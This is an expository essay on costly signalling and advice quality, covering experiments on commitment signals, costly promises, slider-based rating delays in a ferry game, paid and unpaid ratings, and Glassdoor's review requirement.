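An adviser who doesn't care about his client may still treat her well to protect his reputation. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) model people who differ in patience, from 0 for someone who ignores the future to nearly 1 for someone who values it almost as much as the present. Each person first decides whether to contribute to a common good. Others then decide one after another whether to trust him, and he decides each time whether to honor their trust.

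Suppose contributing costs 0.5, repaying trust costs 1, and the next person's trust is worth 2. If people trust only those who contribute, a person contributes if his patience is at least 0.5/2, or 0.25, and repays trust if his patience is at least 1/2, or 0.5. If patience is spread evenly from 0 to 1, three-quarters of people contribute, and two-thirds of contributors repay trust. If contributing cost 1, only people who repay trust would contribute.

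None of these conditions depends on how much good the contribution does. Contributing earns trust because patient people are more willing to bear the cost, and it would earn trust even if it benefited nobody, as some displays of loyalty do. In the model of stakes, by contrast, the usefulness of the help affects who gives it, because the helper cares about the result. A listener who sees an adviser pay a pointless fee might therefore infer that he plans to be around for a long time, which is somewhat reassuring even if he isn't fond of her.

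Lie-Panis and colleagues are mainly interested in excuses. Some people can't easily afford the cost, and others will pretend that they can't. Suppose a website waives its fee for advisers who plead poverty, readers trust excused advisers as much as paying ones, and 40 per cent of false pleas succeed. With the numbers above, advisers with patience between 0.25 and about 0.42 would plead poverty instead of paying. A site that accepted no excuses would keep them paying. But if hardship raised the cost to 2, only advisers with patience of at least 0.67 would pay it, so those between 0.5 and 0.67 would deserve readers' trust but not get it. In the model, lenient rules work better where most people are reliable and excuses are easy to check, and rigid rules work better among strangers.

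### Information as a competitive display

People may go to the trouble of informing others to show off their own abilities rather than to cooperate. Dessalles (2011), in *Providing information can be a stable non-cooperative evolutionary strategy*, points out that people offer information more often than others ask for it, that much of it is trivial, and that they usually address several listeners at once. In 17 hours of recorded family meals in south-west France, talk filled 89 per cent of the time. If information were a valuable favour, people should hand it out more selectively. Dessalles (2017), in *Language*, argues that people compete to inform others because it advertises their alertness and their access to news. In his account, these qualities became valuable in an ally once early humans had weapons that let them kill one another by surprise.

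A standard costly signalling model of such a competition predicts that low-quality individuals stop signalling. Suppose that quality is spread evenly and each signaller can have at most three followers. The best third of the population can then take all the followers, and the other two-thirds would bear the cost of signalling without gaining any. In general, the share who stop signalling is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the maximum number of followers. Raising the cost of signals does not change this share, so the maximum audience size determines who speaks. Without a limit on followers, everyone in Dessalles's simulation would have ended up following two or three stars.

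Dessalles regards this prediction as a fault in the standard model, because nearly everybody talks. In his version, friendship has to be mutual and people have limited time for it, so they become friends with people of about their own ability. Everyone then benefits from signalling, including the least competent. If each person has only one friend, doubling someone's competence quadruples the strength of his signal, up to a threshold. Above it, everyone signals equally strongly, and others can't tell the good from the best. Weak advisers may therefore stop giving advice on a website where a few analysts can attract all the readers, but keep talking among friends.

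Someone who gives advice for display should prefer a large audience and care little about who is in it, whereas someone who gives it out of goodwill toward a particular listener should be just as willing to write to her privately. Barclay and colleagues cite evidence that people place more trust in generosity when the giver distances himself from the prestige it brings. People who advise for display also gain by being first with the news, which gives them a reason to skip checking it. Even so, a vain adviser may be worth following if he would lose face by being wrong.

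### Whether a cost attracts cooperative people

*Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* tests whether people who pay a pointless cost are more cooperative. The 372 participants, all students in the Czech Republic, first said how much they would put into a common fund for every possible average contribution by three other players. The researchers classed 171 as cooperators, who roughly matched what others gave, and 94 as selfish. The other 107 were "tempted" players, who matched small contributions but took advantage of large ones.

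The students then chose a group for a second game about a week later. In each of its five rounds, four players would each have 40 Czech crowns and decide how much to put into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player got back only half of each crown he contributed, so he always earned more by keeping it. The group as a whole earned the most if everyone gave everything. One group required its members to sacrifice part of their 40 crowns before each round to show that they intended to contribute, while the other required no sacrifice. The sacrifice was 6 crowns (15 per cent) for a randomly chosen half of the students and 1 crown (2.5 per cent) for the rest. The table shows the estimated share of each type who chose the group that required a sacrifice.

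| Size of the sacrifice | Cooperators | Tempted players | Selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57% | 46% | 32% |
| 2.5% | 67% | 70% | 61% |

The high cost discouraged selfish players more than cooperators, but it also kept away 43 per cent of the cooperators. If the mix of the three types was the same in both halves of the experiment, the high cost raised the share of cooperators from 46 per cent of all students to about 55 per cent of those who chose to pay. The low cost left the share at about 46 per cent. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions includes zero, so the size of the cost may have made no difference to who joined.

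Of the students, 284 played the second game. Those who had agreed to the high cost contributed more of what they had left than those who had avoided it. They gave nothing in an estimated 6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the others, and everything in 34 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. In the low-cost half, students who had agreed to the cost gave nothing in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for the others, and everything in 26 per cent, compared with 8 per cent.

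The high-cost signallers destroyed 6 crowns in every round, so despite the larger contributions they earned about the same as students who had avoided the high cost. In the low-cost half, signallers earned roughly 10 per cent more than non-signallers. The high cost might have been more worthwhile if students had paid it only once, at the start, as in an initiation ritual.

Three members of the same team ran four more experiments with 1,440 Americans, reported in *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023). Cooperative people were again more likely to choose groups that required a sacrifice, but this time the smaller sacrifice sorted people better. In the first experiment, which had only one round, 45 per cent of cooperators and 20 per cent of the others accepted a sacrifice of 2.5 per cent, while 38 per cent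 of cooperators and 33 per cent of the others accepted one of 15 per cent. The second experiment showed no clear difference between the two levels of sacrifice, and the third had a similar result to the first.

Lang and colleagues suggest that selfish players paid the high cost because they expected it to attract cooperators whom they could exploit. If so, an effective filter partly undermines itself, because cheats gain more from an audience that trusts it. But participants in the third experiment expected signallers to contribute only about 3 per cent more than non-signallers, whatever the cost, which is weak support for this explanation. For now, there is little reason to assume that a higher cost selects more cooperative people, and it also drives some cooperators away.

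In these experiments, paying could itself have made people more cooperative, perhaps because they felt committed afterwards. The fourth American experiment tested this by randomly assigning people to groups that did or did not require a sacrifice, and the sacrifice no longer had the same effects. The voluntary choice seems to have mattered, which suggests that charging all existing members of a website a compulsory fee would not improve their motives. *Intergroup Conflict Drives Commitment Signalling*, an experiment with 2,745 people in eight countries, also found that those who chose to give up money contributed more afterwards and were less likely to defect to a rival group. Conflict between groups made people signal their commitment more, whether the signal was costly or almost symbolic.

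### Free promises and costly ones

None of these experiments gave people the option of simply promising to cooperate. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, compared free promises with costly ones, using 200 participants at the University of Düsseldorf. In each of 15 rounds, the computer paired people at random and made each a cooperative or an uncooperative type with equal probability. Players didn't know their partner's type. Both then chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperative types who both cooperated earned 50 points each, and two players who both refused earned 20 each. Someone who cooperated with a partner who refused earned 10, while the partner got 24. Uncooperative types earned only 22 if both players cooperated, so they always did better by refusing.

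Before choosing, each player could promise to cooperate or say nothing. Breaking a promise carried no penalty. In some sessions the promise was free, in others it cost 3 points, and in the rest players couldn't make one.

In theory, the fee should separate the two types. Suppose cooperative types cooperate only when both players have promised to. A promise then gives a cooperative type an even chance of earning 50 points instead of 20, an average gain of 15. It gives an uncooperative type an even chance of earning 24 instead of 20, an average gain of 2. A fee of 3 lies between these gains, so only cooperative types should pay it, and they should average 32 points after the fee. When promises are free, uncooperative types should make them too, so promises should reveal nothing about a player's type, and cooperative types can expect at most 30 points.

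| | Free promise | Promise costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative types who promised | 82% | 49% |
| Uncooperative types who promised | 43% | 4% |
| Pairs of cooperative types who both cooperated | 81% | 63% |
| Average earnings of cooperative types | 30.8 | 26.8 |

The fee made a promise much more informative. Since the types were equally common, a promise came from a cooperative type about 66 per cent of the time when it was free and about 92 per cent of the time when it carried a fee. But cooperative types made far fewer promises when they had to pay, so they often failed to cooperate with each other. They earned 4 points less than with free promises, though more than the 21.7 they earned when nobody could promise anything. The fees account for only about 1.5 of the 4 points, so most of the loss came from missed cooperation.

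Free promises worked because more than half of the uncooperative types did not make them, although a false promise would have earned them more on average. Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain this by assuming that half of all people never break a promise. Uncooperative people of this sort stay silent because a promise would oblige them to cooperate. The model has an equilibrium in which cooperative types earn 31.25 with free promises and one in which they earn 27 with costly ones, close to the observed figures. This match is limited evidence for the model, because they chose the figure of one half after seeing how people behaved, and the model has other equilibria. Still, their explanation agrees with de Haan and colleagues' finding that a model in which advisers are averse to lying best fitted their data.

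In the stag hunt that Blume and colleagues studied, a small charge stopped most announcements but did little harm, because every player wanted to cooperate if his partner did and silence was easy to interpret. In Düsseldorf, half the players had a reason to refuse to cooperate, so a silent player could be one of them or a cooperative player saving 3 points. When neither player had paid to promise, cooperative types cooperated only 46 per cent of the time. The same problem arises on a website that charges its advisers, because readers can't tell whether a silent adviser means well but finds the fee annoying or has nothing honest to say.

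A fee might compare better with free talk in groups where fewer people mind lying. People who write false reviews for a living presumably don't mind, so a free promise from one of them is worthless.

### Why goodwill does not imply accuracy

A player in Düsseldorf who promised to cooperate could make the promise true by cooperating, but an adviser who says that the mining shares will double can't make them double, however much he wants his listener to prosper. His sacrifice can show at most one thing about his motives, which is that he means what he says.

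A study by Eleanor Power in South India, which *Advertising cooperative phenotype* cites, found that villagers who performed costly religious acts were more likely to be named as people who give good advice. But this measures reputation, and nobody checked whether the advice was right. The devout may well be good advisers on a family quarrel, where discretion and concern matter a lot, but a listener could not infer from this that they are good judges of mining shares. People who care more might also check their facts more carefully, but none of the experiments on cooperation tested this.

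Goodwill can even lower the standard of the advice that people pay to give. When a listener is right 60 per cent of the time on her own and speaking costs 2, an adviser who values a correct choice by her at 10 will speak only if he is at least 80 per cent accurate, as before. A devoted uncle who values it at 40 will speak at 65 per cent. Both pay the same price, so the more she attributes an adviser's payment to affection, the less she can infer from it about his confidence. If the uncle believes he is right 65 per cent of the time but is really right only 55 per cent, he will pay to give her advice worse than her own judgment, while a less devoted adviser with the same mistaken belief would stay quiet.

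## The rating experiment that made extreme scores slow to give

An adviser who means well and knows the answer may still report it badly because reporting it properly is more trouble than it is worth to her, as when a passenger gives a driver five stars out of laziness. *Crowd wisdom enhanced by costly signaling in a virtual rating system* (2019), by Ofer Tchernichovski, Lucas Parra, Daniel Fimiarz, Arnon Lotem and Dalton Conley, tested whether a small burden on raters would make such ratings more informative. The experiment made extreme scores slower to enter than moderate ones, instead of charging people to rate.

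The researchers had not planned to study ratings. Conley explains in Princeton University's *Yelp ratings get better when they cost something* (2019) that they were working on online learning, noticed that their ratings data were poor, and set out to improve the data.

### The ferry game

The team hired players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each player steered a simulated car and collected coins worth one real cent each. Players had to take ferries across lakes that interrupted the roads. Each ride, including the wait, took between 2 and 40 seconds, with all durations equally likely. After each ride, the player had to score the ferry from 0 to 100 before driving on. The game lasted 15 minutes, so time spent on ferries or ratings left less time to collect coins. Everyone's first two rides took 20 and 4 seconds, which gave players a common idea of slow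 and fast. The average player took 17 or 18 rides.

Unlike a real rating site, the game had correct answers, because the researchers knew how long each ferry ride had taken. This let them calculate R², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in ride times that the scores accounted for.

The experiment had six groups of 40 players. One group used a click bar, on which any score took a single click. The other five used a slider that started at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Players held down a button to move the slider at a constant speed, so scores further from the start took longer to enter. They could submit the starting score immediately. According to *Rating device that imposes differential time costs to improve information quality* (2023), a patent that describes the experiments in detail, players could enter any score in less than three seconds. The delay probably cost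 them less than half a cent in lost coins, judging by what they earned in a later, faster version of the game.

### More information from fewer ratings

Players with the click bar rated generously, giving an average score of 78 although fast and slow ferries were equally common. Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2021) report in *Experimenting With Online Governance* that these ratings had an R² of only about 0.14, even though nobody had an incentive to cheat.

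R² was about twice as high with the sliders that started at 50 and 75 as with the click bar, and both improvements were statistically significant. The slider that started at 75 had an R² of 0.30. The sliders that started at 0, 25 or 100 did not differ significantly from the click bar.

The team also sorted the rides into 20 bands by duration and averaged the scores in each band. For the averages to explain 75 per cent of the variation in ferry performance, the team needed about six scores per band from the slider that started at 75, compared with about 20 from the click bar. When the team used all the scores, the averages explained about 90 per cent in every group, so the slider helped most when ratings were scarce.

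To see how much the difference might matter in practice, the team simulated a dispatcher choosing among 20 ferry companies, one for each band. He saw passengers' scores but not the actual delays. At first, he used every company equally often. After every 40 ratings, he used either the company with the highest score slightly more or the one with the lowest score slightly less, continuing until he had halved the average delay. He learned faster from the slider that started at 75 than from the click bar. He learned particularly slowly from the slider that started at 100, on which a perfect score took no time.

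### Calibration without better judgment

The delay improved agreement between players about what a score meant, which the researchers call calibration. Players with a slider were no better at telling fast ferries from slow ones. When the researchers calculated R² separately for each player, it was similar in all six groups, which suggests that the delay didn't make players think harder about each ride.

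Suppose Ann and Ben each take a fast ferry and a slow one. With the click bar, Ann gives them 95 and 85, while Ben, who is harder to please, gives them 60 and 50. Both correctly rate the fast ferry higher, but a listener who sees only Ann's score for the slow ferry and Ben's for the fast one will choose the slow ferry. With a slider that starts at 75, Ann might not bother to push it as far, so she might give 80 and 70, while Ben gives 75 and 65. Neither has become a better judge, since each still puts the ferries ten points apart, but every score for the fast ferry is higher than every score for the slow one.

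More generally, suppose the variance of the scores has three parts: *S* from real differences between ferries, *P* from differences in how generous players are, and *E* from other errors, such as inattention. For scores pooled across players,

R² = *S*/(*S* + *P* + *E*).

*P* drops out of the R² for a single player's scores, so if *S* is 100 and *E* is 200, that R² is 100/300, or 0.33, whatever *P* is. If *P* is 400, meaning that players' personal averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, the pooled R² is 100/700, or 0.14. If the slider reduces *P* to 50, a standard deviation of about 7 points, the pooled R² rises to 100/350, or 0.29. These invented values reproduce the measured doubling without any improvement in individual judgment.

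They also explain most of the reduction in sample size. Averaging *n* scores from different players divides *P* + *E* by *n*, and the R² of the averages reaches 0.75 when (*P* + *E*)/*n* is a third of *S*. That takes 18 scores with the click bar and seven or eight with the slider, close to the 20 and six that the team found. The smaller sample therefore largely reflects the higher R² and is not separate evidence for the slider.

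Much of the calibration probably came from players who didn't move the slider. In the slider groups, scores clustered at the starting position, more so when that position was higher. Players seem to have accepted the starting score when it was close to what they had in mind. The average score across all six groups was 76.5, so a start at 75 gave players a quick answer that was about right for an ordinary ferry. Few players wanted to give an ordinary ferry 0, while a start at 100 made excessive praise the easiest option.

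### Whether scores that took longer were better

If only players with strong opinions are willing to hold down the button, scores far from the slider's starting point should be more informative than scores near it. The team tested this by pooling 3,880 scores from the 200 players with sliders and weighting each score by its distance from the starting point, and therefore by the time it took to give. The weighting raised R² from about 0.19 to 0.27. For the slider that started at 75, removing the scores left at 75 raised R² from 0.30 to 0.37, and weighting by time raised it further to 0.43.

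Weighting by distance can raise R² even if the delay has no effect on how people rate, so this is weaker evidence for costly signalling than it looks. R² depends on the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy, and extra weight on distant scores increases the spread. Suppose the scores form a bell curve around the starting position and predict ferry times equally well, point for point, along the whole scale. Weighting by distance then doubles their variance. The ratio of explained to unexplained variation rises from 0.30/0.70 to 0.60/0.70, so R² rises from 0.30 to 0.46, slightly more than in the experiment. The real scores were lopsided, so this is only a rough comparison. A better test would weight the click-bar scores by their distance from the average, since those scores took no extra time to give.

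Weighting ratings by how long they take to give would also be easy to abuse on a real site. If each rating started at 75, a malicious 0 would count three times as much as an enthusiastic 100.

### Steeper costs and a second game

The researchers next tried sliders that slowed down as they moved away from their starting position, so that an extreme score could take up to ten seconds to give. They tested starting positions of 0, 50 and 75, again with 40 players each. Scores no longer clustered at the top of the scale and were distributed more like a bell curve. But R² did not improve, so a site can't assume that less extreme ratings are more accurate.

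The steeper sliders helped the simulated dispatcher find the best companies but not avoid the worst. When they started at 0 or 50, he took longer to reduce his use of slow ferries than he had with the gentler sliders, and when they started at 75 he did no better. The researchers attribute this to players being willing to spend time on praise but not on blame. A player who has just lost 40 seconds to a slow ferry may not want to spend ten more rating it. This can't explain the result for the slider that started at 0, where the lowest score took no time to give. Low scores may have been less informative there because some players left the slider where it was. Either way, steep sliders could be a bad choice for a site whose readers mainly want warnings, such as which restaurants have made people ill.

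The team suspected that longer waits for extreme scores had failed because players gained too little from rating accurately to accept the delay. They therefore designed a second game to make ratings seem more worthwhile. Ferries from three companies brought coins directly to the player, who earned them four times as fast as before. The researchers told players that accurate scores would maximise their earnings, and occasionally replaced a company that performed badly. The ratings had no effect, but most players afterwards thought they had mattered or might have. In the first game, only 28 per cent of those surveyed thought so.

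Three groups of 40 used the click bar, the gentle slider or the steep slider. Both sliders started at 50, close to the average score of 54 in a pilot study. R² was highest with the steep slider, and significantly higher than with the click bar. No other difference in R² was significant, so the game does not show that the steep slider was better than the gentle one.

In the first 18 trips, when each ferry brought two coins in 4 to 10 seconds, R² was nearly twice as high with the steep slider as with either alternative. The team then widened the range to between one and three coins in 1 to 14 seconds. Players with the click bar or the gentle slider began to bunch their scores at the two ends of the scale, while scores from the steep slider remained spread out. In these later trips, the steep slider's advantage was clearer in mutual information, which measures how much a score reduces uncertainty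 about the ferry, than in R².

Costly signalling theory predicts this, because people who expect to gain more should be willing to give up more. However, the second game also changed the pace, how players earned coins and how closely the starting position matched the average score. To isolate the effect of players' beliefs, researchers would have to run one game twice and tell only half the players that their ratings matter.

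### Whether the slider filtered advisers

Everybody in the ferry game had to give a rating, so the extra time extreme scores took could not have filtered advisers by keeping some of them silent. Conley told Princeton University that it is counterproductive to force everyone to rate or to make rating as easy as possible. The study supports only the claim about ease, because it had no group in which rating was voluntary.

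The researchers' interpretation, though, does not require any players to leave. Tchernichovski and Conley point out that a moderate score took almost no time to give, so after every ride each player could decide whether her enthusiasm or frustration justified a few more seconds. In this account, the delay filters ratings rather than players. Someone who would have given a half-hearted 100 gives a 75 instead, so the remaining 100s come from players who mean them. The delay was the same for everyone, but players with stronger opinions had more reason to accept it, just as a flat fee can separate advisers whose gains differ.

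The dispatcher simulation provides some support for this. When the slider started high, it was easier to avoid poor ferries than to pick out good ones, and when it started low, the reverse was true. The scores that took some effort to reach were therefore more useful.

The results for individual players fit less well. Tchernichovski and Conley write that people became more moderate and thoughtful, giving extreme scores only in extreme cases. If players had become more thoughtful, each player's scores should have followed the ferry times more closely, and they did not. A modest improvement might have been hard to detect with so few rides per player. But moderation alone can explain the better pooled scores, as it did for Ann and Ben. In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, a 2023 study by Tchernichovski, Conley and other colleagues, a slow slider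 lowered average scores, but the most generous raters were still the less accurate ones.

Selection, in the strict sense, requires that people can decline to answer. *Making a Wiser Crowd* (year not given) describes an experiment in which some people chose which questions to answer and others had no choice. The crowd's combined answers were more accurate when people could choose, as one would expect if people have a fair idea of what they know. The ferry players had all just taken the ride they were rating, so there were fewer uninformed ratings to filter out.

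### Calibration without a delay

If the slider works by drawing people towards a common starting point, the delay may be unnecessary. Blumberg (2025), in *Clicks, Drags, and Whips*, describes ten experiments by the marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, with nearly 23,000 participants. People who answered survey questions with a slider gave answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked buttons. For example, slider users rated their own bossiness 3.77 on an eight-point scale, compared with 4.02 for people who clicked. When the slider started on the right, answers moved to the right. People took about the same time to settle on an answer with either method. Brucks and Levav's explanation is that people think about each option as they drag past it, which makes them more likely to choose it.

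A slider's starting position also attracts answers. *Where Should I Start?* (year not given) reports four web surveys in which sliders on 101-point scales started at 25, 50, 75 or 100. Significantly more people chose each of these numbers when the slider started there. The starting position had no consistent effect on scales with 7 or 21 points, so a slider might affect five-star ratings less than it affected the ferries' 0-to-100 ratings.

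A badly chosen suggested rating can make people's ratings less accurate. In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) paid 246 people according to how accurately they rated quality on a slider. Participants saw a range that contained the true quality, and their best strategy was to choose its midpoint. A suggested rating at the top of the scale made them rate too high, while one at the bottom made no difference compared with no suggestion. They could replace the suggestion by clicking anywhere on the slider, so a distant score took no longer to give than a near one.

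People also rated too high when the suggestion was their group's average from the previous round, although that average was irrelevant to the new item. The patent allows the ferry slider's starting position to depend on earlier users' ratings, so a few generous early raters could push up later users' scores.

Clearer wording can calibrate ratings too. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested different verbal scales in an online labour market. Scales with more of their levels on the positive side greatly reduced rating inflation and were much more informative about sellers' quality. A site that has several ratings from each person could also subtract each person's average from their scores. In the example with three sources of variance, this would remove *P* and raise R² to 0.33, slightly above the slider's 0.29, without making anyone wait. Subtracting averages would not help with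 people who rate only once.

Delay may still have had an effect in the ferry game. The natural test would compare the slow slider with one that also starts at 75 but can be moved to any score with a single click. If both produced the same improvement, it would be due to the starting position rather than the delay.

### From ferries to real ratings

Conley told Princeton University that Uber should slow down its rating tool. Whether that would help depends partly on how many passengers would stop rating. If six ratings from a slider are as good as 20 from a click bar, a site could lose up to 70 per cent of its ratings and be no worse off, provided that the people who stopped rating were typical. But busy or mildly satisfied people might stop first. The ferry game didn't test this, because players had to rate before they could go on.

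The players were also unusual raters. Tchernichovski and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk workers may try to game an experiment to save time, and recommend repeating such studies with people recruited in other ways. The risk of gaming is especially relevant when the treatment is a delay, because workers who lose coins every second may accept a starting score that a diner with a free evening would change.

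Only the duration of a ferry ride mattered in the first game, and everyone wanted it to be short. If one player gave a ten-second ride 95 and another gave it 60, readers could learn nothing useful about the ferry from the difference. Restaurants are different because people have different tastes. If half of a restaurant's customers love its food and half hate it, a slider that starts in the middle could make the restaurant look average, and readers wouldn't know that they might either love or hate the food.

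The right starting position also depends on what is being rated. Starting at 75 suited the first game, where scores averaged 76.5, but would have been too high for the second, where the pilot average was 54. A site would have to estimate the average before asking for ratings, and if it based that estimate on old click-bar scores, which are inflated, it would set the starting point too high.

Tchernichovski and Conley explicitly exclude elections from the collective decisions for which they recommend costs, and compare such costs in elections to discriminatory poll taxes. Even a few seconds' delay can be harder on some people than on others, such as those who have trouble holding down a button.

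## Paying people to give advice instead of charging them

Players in the ferry game had to rate each ride before they could drive on. On real sites, many customers never leave a rating, because it takes time and earns them nothing. Some kinds of people are more willing than others to make that effort. Paying for ratings draws in some of those who would otherwise stay silent, so researchers can check whether their advice is better or worse than the advice others give for free.

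### Who stays silent when rating earns nothing

The economist Jonathan Lafky set up a market in the laboratory to find out who rates sellers and why. He reports the results in *Why do people rate?* (2014), and his dissertation, *Three Essays on Online Ratings and Auction Theory* (2010), contains an earlier and fuller account. Two hundred students in Pittsburgh played in groups of five. Two sellers each chose a quality from 0 to 10. A first buyer picked a seller without knowing either one's quality, learned the quality of the chosen seller, and could then rate that seller from 1 to 5. Two later buyers saw any rating before choosing a seller. Each point of quality was worth 92 cents to a buyer and cost the seller 34 cents per sale. Rating was free in some sessions and cost 25 cents in others.

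First buyers rated 89 per cent of the time when rating was free and 36 per cent of the time when it cost 25 cents. The cost discouraged ratings of middling sellers most, as Lafky's model predicts. Without a rating, the two later buyers choose at random, so half of their purchases go to the worse seller. A rating sends both buyers to the better seller, which raises the quality each can expect by half the gap between the sellers. If the gap is *d* points, the later buyers together gain 0.92*d* dollars. A first buyer who values a dollar of theirs at ten cents of his own gains 0.092*d* dollars, which covers the 25 cents only if *d* is above about 2.7. He therefore rates a seller only if it is much better or much worse than he expects the alternative to be.

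A buyer choosing between two sellers loses little when middling ratings disappear, but one who relies on average ratings can be misled. Lafky gives the example of a product with a quality of 5 for 80 per cent of customers and 0 for the rest. He calculates that its average rating would be 3.6 if rating were free and 3.07 if it had a cost, because disappointed customers would be more likely to rate. Sellers may be able to exploit this. In the model in *Harvesting Ratings*, customers rate only when value for money is much better or worse than their alternative offers, so firms can influence their ratings by changing prices.

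Lafky also separated two motives for rating. In some rounds the sellers received a fixed payment, so a rating could only help later buyers. In the others the later buyers received a fixed payment, so a rating could only reward or punish the seller. Only the first buyer knew which kind of round they were in. Some first buyers paid the 25 cents to rate in each kind of round, but helping buyers was the more common motive. Lafky estimates that 27 per cent of first buyers would never pay to help later buyers, while 54 per cent would never pay to affect a seller.

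Charging buyers to rate sellers also led the sellers to offer lower quality. Average quality was 5.2 when rating was free and 3.2 when it cost 25 cents, and the share of sellers who offered a quality of 0 rose from 12 to 34 per cent. They probably realised that fewer buyers would report them. The ferry game could not have shown this effect, because the researchers set the ferries' speeds.

People may also stay silent because a case is hard to judge. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) makes this argument about Community Notes, a scheme in which volunteers on the social network X rate one another's fact-checks. Volunteers can skip any note that takes effort to assess, gain nothing by rating it, and can leave it to others who would do just as well. Notes on obviously false claims should therefore collect favourable ratings faster than notes on plausible ones, although readers probably need more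 help with the latter.

### A bonus for rating

In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, Tchernichovski and Conley, with Seth Frey and Nori Jacoby, tested what happens when people who would otherwise stay silent receive a reward. Players had to find the best of nine options, and on every turn they chose between two of them. In a plain version, each option was a lever that always paid the same number of coins, from one to nine. In a ferry version, each was a type of ferry that took between 2 and 20 seconds.

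Every five turns, players decided whether to join a club. Members saw each option's average rating on a public dashboard and could add a rating after each turn, or decline without penalty. Non-members did not see or give ratings. The study's free riders are members who used the dashboard but declined to rate. For part of the game, players earned a small bonus for each rating, whatever score they gave. Some players could earn the bonus only early in the game, and others only later.

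| | Ferry version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated without the bonus | 35% | 37% |
| Turns rated with the bonus | 70% | 51% |
| Players who rated more often with the bonus | 46% | 29% |
| Mean R² of those players | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Mean R² of the other players | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The researchers calculated R² from each player's own scores, and only for players who rated at least five times. This excludes people who rarely rated, paid or not, so the comparison is mainly between people who rated because of the bonus and people who rated without needing one. Those who needed the bonus were about twice as accurate by this measure.

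The bonus mainly changed who was rating, and does not seem to have made anyone more careful. When it ended, the players who had responded to it submitted far fewer ratings (276, down from 803), but the pooled R² of those ratings was 0.21 with the bonus and 0.17 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers measured the benefit to listeners by simulating how quickly the dashboard would rank the options correctly. They scored each ranking by the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. The dashboard took more than 500 turns to reach half the maximum score with unpaid ratings and about 80 with paid ones. The bonus doubled the number of ratings, which alone should have cut the time to roughly 250 turns. The rest of the improvement probably came from more accurate ratings.

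### Why the eager raters were less accurate

The eager raters were not obviously worse at judging quantities. Before the game, all the players estimated the number of matches in 12 pictures, and those who later responded to the bonus did not do significantly better. Skill at this task accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in rating accuracy in the plain version of the game and 1 per cent in the ferry version.

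Players' average scores predicted their accuracy better, accounting for 19 per cent of the variation in the plain version and 27 per cent in the ferry version. Those who gave higher scores were less accurate. Players who responded to the bonus gave lower scores, even though they had chosen slightly better options. The researchers therefore suggest that eager contributors score too generously and that reluctant ones balance them out.

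Consistent generosity doesn't lower the R² for one person's scores, so generosity alone can't explain the difference. A player loses accuracy only if she stops distinguishing between the ferries, for example by giving them all about 90. She might do this because she dislikes criticising, or because she feels that agreeing to rate is already a good deed and she needn't do it carefully.

The researchers tested whether people gave high scores only out of laziness by giving another group a slow slider like the one in the 2019 study. The slider lowered average scores, but the generous raters were still less accurate, which fits the 2019 finding that players with a slider were no better at telling ferries apart. Someone who used to give every ferry 90 can give every ferry 65 instead, which takes less time with the slider but is no more informative. The link between generosity and accuracy did look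 weaker with the slider, where generosity accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so laziness may be part of the explanation.

Another group filled in personality questionnaires after playing the ferry game. Players who scored higher on altruism were less accurate (*r* = −0.62) and responded less to the bonus (*r* = −0.33). The first correlation is unusually strong for a short questionnaire, but the group had only 68 valid participants, and playing the game may have influenced their answers, so the result needs replication.

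Tchernichovski and his co-authors warn that none of this establishes a cause. Without a bonus, players earned more by not rating, so free riders may have been more rational or more attentive than other players. Some competitive players may have submitted bad ratings on purpose to get ahead, and others may have rated often to help themselves remember the options. The researchers think such players were a minority but can't rule them out. They also don't know whether a bonus would eventually discourage people who had been happy to rate for nothing.

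### How far this contradicts the idea of a filter

An unpaid rating takes about the same effort from everyone, so the effort works like a small flat fee. Suppose the effort is equivalent to losing 1 cent, an eager player values being helpful at 2 cents, and a reluctant player doesn't value it at all. Only the eager player rates. An extra charge of half a cent wouldn't change that, but a bonus of 2 cents would bring in both. If the reluctant player is more accurate, the effort screens out the better adviser, just as a fee does when unreliable advisers earn a commission, although the eager player, unlike those advisers, means well.

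The experiment is therefore good evidence against assuming that advice is better when it comes from people who will bear a cost to help others. It is weaker evidence against charging advisers who are ignorant or have something to sell, because everyone who rated an option had just tried it, and few players had much to gain by misleading others. The experiment also had no fee, so it can't show who would have paid one.

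The design limits how far the case for a bonus extends. Players received the bonus for any rating, so they could have collected it by entering random scores. Those who responded to the bonus evidently didn't do this much, but a website that pays for reviews would also attract people who have never used the product. Paid online work already has this problem. The researchers detected and excluded automated programs in 11 per cent of cases in their ordinary participant groups.

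The reluctant raters were also already using the information. Members who sometimes declined to rate were more accurate than members who always rated, while players who sometimes left the club were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who always stayed. The bonus raised club membership only from 66 to 74 per cent, but it cut free riding among members from 23 to 10 per cent. These results support paying a site's regular readers to contribute, but not paying strangers. An investors' website, for example, might do well to reward subscribers who read every post but never write one.

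### Asking readers for a review in return

Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, rewards its readers for contributing. After looking at three items, such as reviews or salaries, a first-time visitor has to submit a review to see more. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared reviews written in response to this rule with voluntary ones, in a sample of 188,623. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and employers, they found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five.

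These differences largely cancelled out in the average rating, which was only 0.035 stars higher for voluntary reviews. But they changed how industries compared. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the reviews that the rule prompted, but below it in the voluntary ones.

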